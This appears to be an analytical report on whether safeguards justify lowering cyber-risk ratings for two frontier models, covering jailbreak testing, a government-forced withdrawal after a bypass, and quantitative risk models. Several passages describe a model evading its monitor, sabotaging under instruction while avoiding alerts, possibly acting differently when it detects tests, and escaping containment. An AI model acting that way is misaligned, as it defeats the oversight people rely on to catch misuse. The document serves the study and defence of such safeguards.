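OpenAI's test with adaptive attackers is better suited to this question. It gives the attacker n attempts and counts the model as safe only if all n fail. Astra improved on earlier models, but the review on LessWrong describes its worst-case score as far from 100% and concludes that anyone determined to jailbreak Astra will succeed, though the outside monitoring may catch them. This reading is fair because the test left out the classifiers and the bans.

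So the attacker's real budget depends largely on how quickly OpenAI notices. OpenAI describes a rapid-response team that works around the clock, but for Astra it doesn't publish how fast staff fix a known jailbreak, how many accounts testers can open without detection, or the chance that a failed attempt leads to a ban. OpenAI does report in the system card that one part of its automated jailbreak testing used about 200,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip). That is a large effort, but it doesn't show how much money or time an attacker would need, partly because OpenAI's testers could read the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules.

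### Would the layers fail together?

Astra's refusals and classifiers both rely on AI systems judging the same conversation. OpenAI says that for biology it trains the refusals separately from the classifiers so that their failures are less related. It doesn't say this when describing its cyber training. The classifier that reads the model's internal activity may make shared failures less likely, since it uses different information from one that reads text.

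The results for GPT-5.6 show how often safeguards can fail on the same cases. In a test on difficult examples, OpenAI's misuse monitor caught 74.9% of risky cyber prompts, 79.8% of risky answers, and 80.6% of cases overall. The overall figure seems to count a case as caught if either check flagged it. If the two checks had failed independently, both would have missed about 5% of cases (0.251 × 0.202), but both missed 19%. Almost every case that got past the check on answers had also got past the check on prompts.

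These aren't Astra's figures, and two checks within one monitor probably share more failures than a refusal and a classifier do, but they show why overlap matters. Suppose a monitor that misses 19.4% of cases backed up Astra's refusals. If the two failed independently, 1.6% of the jailbreak prompts would get past both, and ten independent tries would succeed about 15% of the time. If the monitor missed every prompt that the refusals missed, 8.5% would get past both, and the success rate over ten tries would return to 59%. The tests with the classifiers on suggest that Astra does much better than the second case, but OpenAI doesn't publish an overall rate at which attacks get past all the safeguards.

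The safeguards against Astra acting on its own could also fail together. The monitor relies partly on the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts, and Astra is much better than earlier models at controlling what it writes there. When OpenAI told models to follow an arbitrary rule about their reasoning, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of medium-length cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. When OpenAI told Astra to secretly sabotage its systems, Astra sometimes avoided triggering the top-priority alert that calls in the security team. A sensitive monitor built for that test, with access to both reasoning and actions, caught nearly everything.

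OpenAI answers that Astra is less likely to misbehave in the first place. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI gave each model very hard hacking tasks and placed decoy targets in the surrounding systems. Sol attacked the decoys in 55.4% of cases and Astra never did. The LessWrong review describes this result as alarming, because a model that recognised the decoys would also leave them alone. It notes that Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6% of simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol.

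That figure comes from different tasks, so it doesn't show how often Astra recognised the decoys. OpenAI trained Astra with penalties for cheating, which could produce the same zero, and the decoy test can't distinguish between the two explanations. Six days after release, OpenAI added a warning to the card that such a result doesn't establish that Astra would respect every limit in other settings.

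AISI's findings are similarly limited. AISI concluded that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but didn't test whether Astra does so. OpenAI has committed not to let monitoring get worse beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that its models behave well.

### Why OpenAI judged this sufficient

OpenAI gave two requirements for a model at this level. Its safeguards must "robustly prevent" attackers from using Astra to exploit unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or to attack hardened targets from start to finish. They must also quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. These requirements are the closest OpenAI has come to publishing the standard for Critical models that its 2025 framework left open, but OpenAI doesn't say what test result would fail either one.

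The company argued that it met them because Astra refuses more, stays within its task more reliably and runs under closer monitoring than Sol did. It had also delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened its safeguards, and it planned to open the most advanced cyber features in stages. It expected the launch safeguards to block more legitimate work than it ultimately wants. These steps show that the rating had consequences inside the company, including delays.

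One of OpenAI's supporting claims goes beyond its published evidence. OpenAI wrote that its earlier production safeguards "would have prevented" the Hugging Face intrusion, but its technical report claimed only that they would have detected it.

OpenAI also argues that defenders need these tools soon. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may help defenders more than attackers. In July, the company supported the wide release of GPT-5.6 partly by pointing out that the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. That argument is weaker for Astra, which can also build the exploits, so the case for release now depends more on the safeguards.

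The full argument is in the internal Safeguards Report. OpenAI publishes a summary that leaves out details that could help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold the wording of a jailbreak or a list of weak points, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI publishes no estimate of expected loss, no probability for any of the three catastrophes and no period for which the finding holds. An attacker would learn little from a sentence such as "we think the yearly chance of a $1 billion incident caused by Astra is below 2%".

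The public evidence supports only the conclusion that an ordinary user will find it harder to get a given piece of hacking help from Astra than from Sol. It doesn't show how much risk remains, and outsiders can't check whether that amount is small enough. The private report may contain a better argument, but the public can't verify that.

Much of the outside reaction focused on monitoring rather than misuse. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) called it unusual that the model was both better aligned and, in some adversarial conditions, harder to monitor. Gonzales (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, called this combination an uncomfortable tradeoff. According to the LessWrong review, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed that the company had done its standard testing with the government, which asked for no changes. The reviewer doubts that the officials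 understood what they saw. Even if they did, the fact that they asked for no changes is weak evidence unless the public knows what they tested.

### What has changed since the release

OpenAI soon gave people new ways to use Astra. On 29 September, it added an appendix to the system card covering "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. An agent that works without pause has more chances to cause harm than one that answers a single request, so this kind of change should prompt a new risk estimate. On 5 November, the company announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work, according to the list of posts in OpenAI's *Safety*. The tests of Astra's public safeguards may not apply to it.

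In November, OpenAI disclosed another containment failure, in which a research model gained limited internet access. The company paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after the incident. This is evidence against the idea that the stricter controls of August, which were part of the case for going ahead with Astra, had solved the containment problem. It doesn't show that Astra's public safeguards failed.

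OpenAI has since cut live internet access from frontier training. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that a job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Reviewers can test a time limit, which makes it more useful to them than a promise of "rapid" containment. But the limit covers only the time after the order, and in June OpenAI's staff had an alert and decided not to stop the run.

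OpenAI's position on safety cases has also changed. In late September, it wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run (the stage of training that rewards a model for good results) continues. It acknowledged that safety cases for AI would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. Astra had been on sale for more than two months by then. A published safety case for Astra would have to connect the test results to the three catastrophes step by step, which the system card doesn't do.

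Outsiders may soon see more. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, announced that four research organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. These assessors could help most with Astra's cyber rating by reading the Safeguards Report and saying publicly whether its evidence supports the word "sufficiently".

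## Judging the Claude Fable 5 release

The effect of safeguards is easier to isolate with Claude Fable 5 than with Astra, because Mythos 5 is the same model without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic's case for releasing Fable 5 to everyone therefore rests on the safeguards alone. On 9 June 2026, the company released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5 only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software, but both models were offline three days later.

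### What the safeguards hold back

When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, the older, weaker Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead. The safeguards are therefore supposed to reduce Fable 5's hacking ability from Mythos 5's level to Opus 4.8's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) shows how large that reduction is.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproduces a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |
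| OSS-Fuzz: finds a flaw and gains some control of the program's memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| ExploitBench: share of the steps towards a full browser exploit | 78% | 40% |
| Firefox: turns a known crash into a working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |

The two models are close at reproducing known flaws and far apart at building exploits. On the Firefox test, a perfect classifier would cut the success rate by about 90%, and the remaining 10% is what Opus 4.8 can do. (The test leaves out some of the browser's defences, so it overstates what either model could do to a real user.)

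AISI also tested an early version of Mythos 5. The model completed a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, though nobody was defending the network. AISI judged that the model could attack small, weakly secured networks once inside them.

Anthropic's published cyber tier doesn't reflect the difference between the two releases, so the downgrade is visible only in who may use the model. Under the company's two-tier compliance framework, a Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known attack methods but needs people to complete large operations, while a Tier 2 model can run whole operations alone and develop new attacks. Anthropic put Mythos 5 in Tier 1 but still added the blocking safeguards to Fable 5 because the test scores were so high.

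### How the fallback works and what it covers

Anthropic checks requests in two stages. A probe, which is a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate AI model. That model takes the probe's result into account when it decides whether to block the conversation. If it does, Opus 4.8 takes over on most interfaces and the user gets a notice.

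In Anthropic's ExploitBench runs, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. However, nobody in these runs was trying to evade the safeguards.

After Fable 5 returned to the market in July, Anthropic published a list of what the classifiers are for. In the list, "dual use" means useful for both attack and defence.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
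|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, data theft | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Building exploits, penetration testing, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a precaution |
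| Benign | Secure coding, patching, analysing logs | Allow, with some false alarms |

Anthropic calls the precaution in the third row a safety margin. The company blocks requests that are probably harmless so that a harmful request has to look very innocent to get through. It made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The cyber classifiers don't cover fraud and scams unless they involve malware or other hacking, though Anthropic has separate classifiers for some out-of-scope uses. Payment fraud makes up a large share of cyber insurers' incidents, so a reviewer can't use the cyber classifiers' results to estimate how much Fable 5 adds to insurers' total losses.

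At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure also covers the biology, chemistry and distillation classifiers (distillation is copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). Customers can use it to estimate how often they will be interrupted, but it doesn't measure how well the safeguards work. If one session in 1,000 were an attempted attack and the classifiers missed every attack, the rate could still be below 5%.

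Anthropic also closed one gap in coverage by requiring 30 days of data retention for all traffic on models of this class, including traffic from business customers. This gives investigators a month to search for anything a classifier misses.

### The evidence at launch

Anthropic's launch post said that an outside bug bounty, which pays people who find jailbreaks, had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. The system card shows that testers spent those hours on a different model, Opus 4.8. Its safeguards were similar, with the same classifier but not an identical probe. The bounty on Fable 5 itself was much smaller.

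| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that each worked on one simple task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single hacking questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
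| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt one jailbreak, five more seeking a universal one | One Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No jailbreak |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No help with harmful single requests |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | Completed 5% of tasks, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |

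Attempts in the public bounty averaged 36 seconds, which suggests that many were quick. Participants also had no direct programming access to the model, so they couldn't run the highly automated attacks that a well-equipped criminal would. That they found no universal jailbreak is some evidence that one isn't very easy to find, but it doesn't rule one out.

The unnamed partner and AISI both tested the final launch safeguards and got opposite results on single questions. The partner used public jailbreaks, while AISI developed its own within hours. Blocking known jailbreaks helps against amateurs, but is poor evidence that the safeguards would stop an attacker who can devise new ones.

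When Fable 5 went on sale, AISI was still trying to complete long attacks reliably. It warned that its results were interim and that the time it had taken did not measure how robust the safeguards were compared with others. Even so, one of the most capable testers was making progress towards a universal jailbreak on the day of release. Anthropic disclosed this but did not wait for the outcome before releasing the model.

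Anthropic says it expects the classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts." This comes close to specifying how much effort an attack would take, which OpenAI never did for Astra. But several days isn't long for a ransomware gang. Anthropic's stated aim was to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale, so the safeguards also depend on how quickly Anthropic detects and fixes a failure.

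### Why Fable 5 went offline

The first test of that response came when researchers at Amazon, a cloud provider and major investor in Anthropic, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon called administration officials about it on the evening of Thursday 11 June, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning. Amazon has not said why it ran the tests. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

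There are conflicting accounts of Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, later wrote that officials had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. Politico reported that Amodei argued the bypass was narrow.

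At about 5:30 p.m., the White House sent a letter putting both models under export controls. The order barred access by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Users lost access by about 10 p.m.

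Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House hadn't raised the matter with the company. If the suspicion was right, it would be a stronger reason for the order than anything in Amazon's report.

According to Anthropic, the bypass got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request. She says Anthropic isn't paying her, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that she found the bypass easy but thought the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk. She considered the help the researchers received to be ordinary defensive help that the model should give. Moussouris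 and others signed an open letter asking the Commerce Department to lift the controls.

### Why it came back

The government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The company had also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and computing power for testing.

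The 99% applies to one known technique, so it doesn't show how well the new classifier would work against a new one. Anthropic adds that researchers from CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That finding supports the redeployment, but it makes the withdrawal harder to understand, because the old safeguards had alarmed the government. Anthropic's account doesn't include the government's reasons for lifting the controls.

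Anthropic had a working fix within 18 days of the order, which gives a rough upper limit on repair time. The model was offline during that period, so nobody could exploit the flaw. A reviewer would want to know how long such a fix takes when the model stays online. The new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding, and Moussouris criticised "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders" after the model returned.

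### Could weaker models have done the same?

Anthropic's main defence was that the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. It reported that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight models it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

This is good evidence about the outputs in Amazon's report. If eight other models can write the same code, that code is not a reason to keep Fable 5 off the market. The capability tests support this conclusion, because Mythos 5 was only slightly better than Opus 4.8 at reproducing known flaws, and most of the outputs Amazon obtained identified flaws.

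But the comparison can't show how much of Mythos 5's ability the bypass would have unlocked on harder tasks. If every model can solve the tasks in the report, a bypass that unlocked all of that ability would have produced the same results as one that unlocked almost none.

A better test would apply the bypass to tasks that Mythos 5 can do and Opus 4.8 mostly can't, such as those in the Firefox test. In 20 attempts, a fully unlocked Fable 5 should produce about 18 working exploits, and a model at the level of Opus 4.8 about two. Anthropic says the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but the only testing it describes is the comparison on Amazon's tasks. That comparison doesn't establish the claim, though it may well be true, because the classifiers could have blocked harder requests even when the bypass got easier ones through.

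Cost matters too, because a stronger model that does the same work more cheaply, as Irregular found with Astra, could increase the number of attacks without enabling any new kind.

### Added risk and total risk

Anthropic's defence concerns added risk, the harm that would not happen if Fable 5 were unavailable. Total risk is all the harm from AI-assisted attacks, whichever model the attackers use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers using other AI models cause $300 million of damage a year. After Fable 5 comes out, the total rises to $310 million. Many attackers also switch to Fable 5, so $200 million of that damage involves it.

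Fable 5 adds $10 million of risk, which is also how much a successful withdrawal would save. Most of the $200 million in damage would happen even if the model were withdrawn, although that figure is more alarming. A hospital setting its security budget, or an insurer setting its prices, needs the $310 million figure.

Added risk was therefore the right measure for deciding whether to withdraw Fable 5. It can also be negative. If defenders used the model to prevent $30 million of damage, the total would fall to $280 million, which is essentially Moussouris's argument. Nobody has published a measurement of either effect.

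But low added risk doesn't mean a model is safe, because the risk without it may already be high. Low added risk from each release can also hide a steady increase in the total. If each of ten releases increases the damage by 10%, every developer can truthfully say its own model made a small difference, while the total grows to 2.6 times what it was.

The choice of baseline can make this worse. Anthropic defines marginal risk by comparing its models with those of other developers, but five of the eight models that reproduced the exploit demonstration were its own. The argument still holds here because the other three, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, came from other developers.

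The system card's broader claim, that Fable 5 gives no uplift over Opus 4.8, is weaker on this point because Opus 4.8 is also an Anthropic model. Opus 4.8 scored 40% on ExploitBench, already somewhat above the 34% scored by GPT-5.5, the strongest competitor in that test. At best, the claim shows that Fable 5 is no more dangerous than a model Anthropic had already released, and it does not quantify how dangerous that model is.

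### A scale for jailbreaks

The dispute in June was hard to settle partly because Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale while working on a shared framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores each jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
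- How many different hacking tasks does it work on?
- How little effort and skill does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can an attacker get hold of it?

Scorers add up the four results to get a level. Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below it.

| Level | Severity | What belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| CJS-0 | None, or "informational" | A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools, however easy it is to use |
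| CJS-1 | Low | A low combined score, with some real gain for the attacker |
| CJS-2 | Medium | A higher combined score; Anthropic expects most narrow but harmful jailbreaks to be of low to moderate severity |
| CJS-3 | High | A serious jailbreak that falls short of the top level, for example because it is hard to find |
| CJS-4 | Critical | One that is easy to find and use, works across many tasks, and unlocks a very capable model |

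The combined score sets a minimum level. Scorers can raise it, for instance if the jailbreak has no quick fix or has already exposed a severe flaw in widely used software.

The first question matters most because a score of zero on it ends the assessment. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw before anyone knew of it would have been severe, but one that reveals it today is CJS-0 because every scanner can find it. The Amazon bypass would also be CJS-0 if Anthropic's account of it is correct. The scale therefore measures added risk, so a scorer who tests a jailbreak only on easy tasks will grade it too low.

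The fourth question also has a weakness. A jailbreak scores zero on it if finding the jailbreak takes months of specialist work. That is sensible for most criminals, but a government agency can spend those months and may do the most harm. Scorers can correct for this by raising the level, but only if they think to do so.

Insurers judge the severity of an incident mainly by what it cost. The CJS scale rates a jailbreak by what it could lead to, before any losses are known, and doesn't measure money or victims. This makes it faster, which a lab needs when it has to decide overnight whether to pull a model, but also easier to get wrong. For example, WannaCry cost insurers far less than NotPetya, and a grade based on how the malware worked would probably not have reflected that difference.

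The CJS scale is closer to the way an insurer multiplies factors to set a price, because each step on the scale is a constant multiple, so adding scores amounts to multiplying. But insurers can check their factors against claims. Anthropic could make a similar check possible by publishing how many accounts used each jailbreak it graded, and for what. Having someone else do the grading would also help, because a lab has a reason to prefer low grades for its own models.

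### Fable 5.1 and the November pause

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), some users could expect roughly 60% fewer interruptions from the cyber safeguards per session. The reduction comes partly from fewer false alarms and partly from a change of policy. Fable 5.1 will look for flaws in source code for anyone who asks, but it still blocks the same search in compiled programs, where attackers benefit more. It therefore appears to permit some of what Amazon needed a bypass to obtain in June.

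The underlying model had also become better at hacking. It built working exploits in 98.0% of attempts on the Firefox test, up from 88.4%, and Anthropic wrote that the model was getting closer to Tier 2. Fable 5.1's safeguards were about as robust as Fable 5's against Anthropic's automated attacker. Residual risk would normally rise when a model becomes more capable and its safeguards stay about as strong.

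Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, or Fable 5.1, which were released in that order. "Critical" is the top of the severity scale, so this finding doesn't exclude jailbreaks with lower ratings. Even a universal jailbreak might be rated only "high" if it took an expert team a month to find.

Among the outside testers, Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent over 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions the testers got a working exploit, but a weaker model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do as well unaided. It made the same argument in June based on a test result, but this time it is a prediction. 10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon.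 An automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan got useful answers to two of 200 questions, neither of which was in the clearly harmful half.

These results are encouraging, and they come from tests on the model Anthropic sold, unlike most of the testing hours behind the launch claim for Fable 5. But the card's section on jailbreak testing doesn't mention AISI, which had made the most progress against Fable 5's safeguards on realistic attacks. It would be useful to know whether AISI ever completed its jailbreak.

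On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the general release of new frontier models. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require." At the same time, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model.

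The pause follows from applying the basic formula for residual risk to a more capable model, so it isn't evidence that Fable 5's safeguards have failed. It also shows that Anthropic has a standard that its classifiers can fail, and that it will delay sales when they do. In the passage that CyberScoop quotes, Amodei doesn't say what the standard is. If Anthropic published the standard and the classifiers' scores, outsiders could see by what margin Fable 5 had passed and whether it would pass today.

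## What evidence would justify a lower rating

A published standard for safeguards would help outsiders only if it connected test results to harm. Most safeguard tests measure only the share of requests blocked or the hours that testers spent. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a lab could make that connection.

### From testers' hours to expected harm

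Their example is a hypothetical lab that wants to show its model won't help novices cause large-scale harm. A novice here is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The method has four steps:

1. Set a harm threshold. The lab turns a label such as "low" into a number, for instance a maximum expected damage per year.
2. Measure the effort it takes to get past the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the ways to cause the harm. A paid red team tries to get useful answers. The lab records how many requests each tester has got through after each hour of work. A separate team estimates how long a banned attacker needs to get a new account, and the lab adds that time.
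3. Put the results into an uplift model, which estimates how much extra harm attackers cause because the AI model is available.
4. Keep testing after release and update the estimate. If it is heading for the threshold, the lab has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

The uplift model uses this formula:

yearly harm = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

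The average chance of success depends on how long attackers are willing to work and how likely they are to succeed after working that long. Safeguards slow attackers down, so more of them give up before they succeed.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people a year attempt an attack that costs $10 million if it succeeds. With an unsafeguarded model, 30 days of work gives a 10% chance of success, and half of the attackers will work that long. That makes 50 successes and $500 million of damage. Safeguards raise the work needed for the same chance to 90 days, and only 4% of the attackers will work that long. That makes four successes and $40 million of damage, so the safeguards are 92% effective. If one attack a year would have succeeded without the model, the safeguarded model adds $30 million of damage.

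Suppose the red team then finds a way past the safeguards that adds only 10 days to an attack, and 40% of attackers will work for 40 days. Damage rises to $400 million and effectiveness falls to 20%. The safeguards could block the same share of a fixed list of prompts in both cases.

A red-team test is only as good as its testers. Clymer and colleagues want testers who are more skilled than the expected attackers, earn large sums for succeeding and have no shares in the lab. The lab also shouldn't train its safeguards on the testers' attempts, except through its ordinary patching, because the safeguards would then work better against the testers than against real attackers.

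The published evidence for Astra and Fable 5 covers parts of the second step and none of the third. The method is also harder to apply to hacking, for reasons that Clymer and colleagues partly anticipate. They simulate a universal jailbreak appearing after release, and in their example the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so responding within a month is fast enough. They write that the argument is hard to make when an attacker needs only a few requests or a few days. Astra built an attack on a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Hacking can also cause harm in many ways, which makes it hard to write a representative set of requests. They suggest testing the tasks that should be easiest to unlock, reasoning that an attacker who can't unlock those can't unlock the others.

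The uplift model is a self-described "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". It also leaves out skilled criminals and states, whose skill, patience and money would need separate estimates.

Safety engineers object that AI safety cases begin too late. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that in industries such as aerospace and nuclear power, a safety case starts with the design and continues until the system is retired. AI safety cases mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release, and risk becoming "paper safety", documents that rubber-stamp a decision. Clymer and colleagues' method partly avoids this because testing continues after release. But a safety case limited to public access would not have covered the intrusion at Hugging Face, which happened during a test inside OpenAI.

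### Estimating the inherent risk

In the example above, the $500 million was invented. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, try to estimate such a figure for hacking. They model nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each scenario:

yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

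To estimate the chance of success, the risk model divides an attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The steps include getting into a network, moving through it and taking data out. An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so the model multiplies their probabilities. Modest help at each step can therefore make the whole attack much more likely to succeed. Five steps with a 60% chance each give an 8% chance overall, and raising each to 80% gives 33%. If AI also doubles the number of attackers, yearly harm rises more than eightfold.

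The researchers then link these factors to AI scores on two tests: Cybench, a set of 40 staged hacking exercises, and BountyBench, which has 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. An expert looks at a task and estimates, for example, how many attackers there would be if an AI could solve it. For one scenario, ransomware against small companies, nine cybersecurity specialists made estimates, discussed them and then estimated again. Each round took 50 estimates per person, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five experts. They then repeatedly drew random values from the estimates to produce a range for yearly harm.

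AI models from autumn 2025 raised the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The researchers attribute these decreases partly to the simulated experts, whose answers treated AI tools as a hindrance to skilled attackers and gave ranges that were too narrow.

The nine specialists expected a much larger increase in harm in the small-company scenario than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times larger. If risk tiers are a factor of ten apart, the choice between the two groups' estimates could move a model by a whole tier, as much as safeguards that prevent 90% of the harm would.

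The estimates have other large uncertainties. Attackers seldom publish their failures, so even the success rates without AI are partly guesses. The model leaves out defenders' responses, and its questions about typical values may miss rare, enormous losses. The specialists also became less certain as the hypothetical AI became more capable, which matters because the models of late 2026 are much stronger than those of 2025. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

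Their model estimates inherent risk because it assumes that attackers can use all of the AI's abilities. To get residual risk, they suggest multiplying this estimate by the chance that an attacker can get full access. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar multiplier. It is 1 for public access and lower for vetted users, and it can be above 1 for a model whose weights anyone can download.

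The researchers start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A model that raised cybercrime by 1% would therefore add about $5 billion a year, with a range of $1 billion to $10 billion. The researchers chose the multipliers as illustrations, and they say their evidence is weakest on how well release conditions work, which is the number a downgrade depends on.

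### Whether such estimates are good enough to use

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, agree that a limit on expected harm is the right standard in principle. US aviation has a similar limit, under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. But Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable for a strict rule. They also warn that a numerical limit could give labs a reason to produce artificially low estimates. They recommend using risk limits to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on those thresholds to make decisions.

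Murray and colleagues reply that without measuring the risk, nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether that reduction is enough. Publishing a number, even a poor one, also lets experts find out exactly where they disagree.

The objection is a good reason not to let one number decide a release, but it doesn't justify lowering a rating without giving numbers. A lab that lowers a rating because of its safeguards is claiming that they prevent a large share of the harm, and that claim is harder to check if the lab doesn't say how large.

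A downgrade also needs less information than a full risk estimate. If nobody knows whether an average attack costs $1 million or $10 million, that uncertainty raises or lowers inherent and residual risk together, and it cancels out when one is divided by the other. The lab only has to estimate the share of harm prevented. (The uncertainty doesn't cancel if the safeguards stop small attacks better than large ones.)

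### How much the safeguards must prevent

Suppose each risk tier stands for ten times as much expected harm as the one below. To move a model down one tier, the safeguards have to prevent 90% of the harm overall. Since safeguards work only where they run, the condition is:

coverage × effectiveness ≥ 0.9

For two tiers, the product has to reach 0.99.

| Coverage | Effectiveness needed for one tier | Effectiveness needed for two tiers |
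|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 99% |
| 99% | 90.9% | 100% |
| 95% | 94.7% | Impossible |
| 90% | 100% | Impossible |
| 85% | Impossible | Impossible |

At 85% coverage, no improvement to the classifiers can justify the downgrade until the lab extends them to more routes.

These are minimum figures. At 95% coverage, the effectiveness needed to lower the rating by one tier rises from 94.7% to 99.7% if attackers whom the safeguards stop still cause 5% of the prevented harm through an unprotected route. A 2% yearly chance that someone steals the weights and causes the full unsafeguarded harm would, alone, raise the requirement from 94.7% to about 96.7%. With both, no level of effectiveness would be enough to lower the rating by one tier.

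Time without working safeguards also counts as missing coverage. In June, Anthropic had a fix for the Fable 5 bypass within 18 days. If three universal jailbreaks a year each went unfixed for 18 days, the safeguards would be down for 54 days, or about 15% of the year. If attackers knew about each jailbreak immediately and attacked at a steady rate, this downtime would rule out the downgrade even if the safeguards were perfect for the rest of the year.

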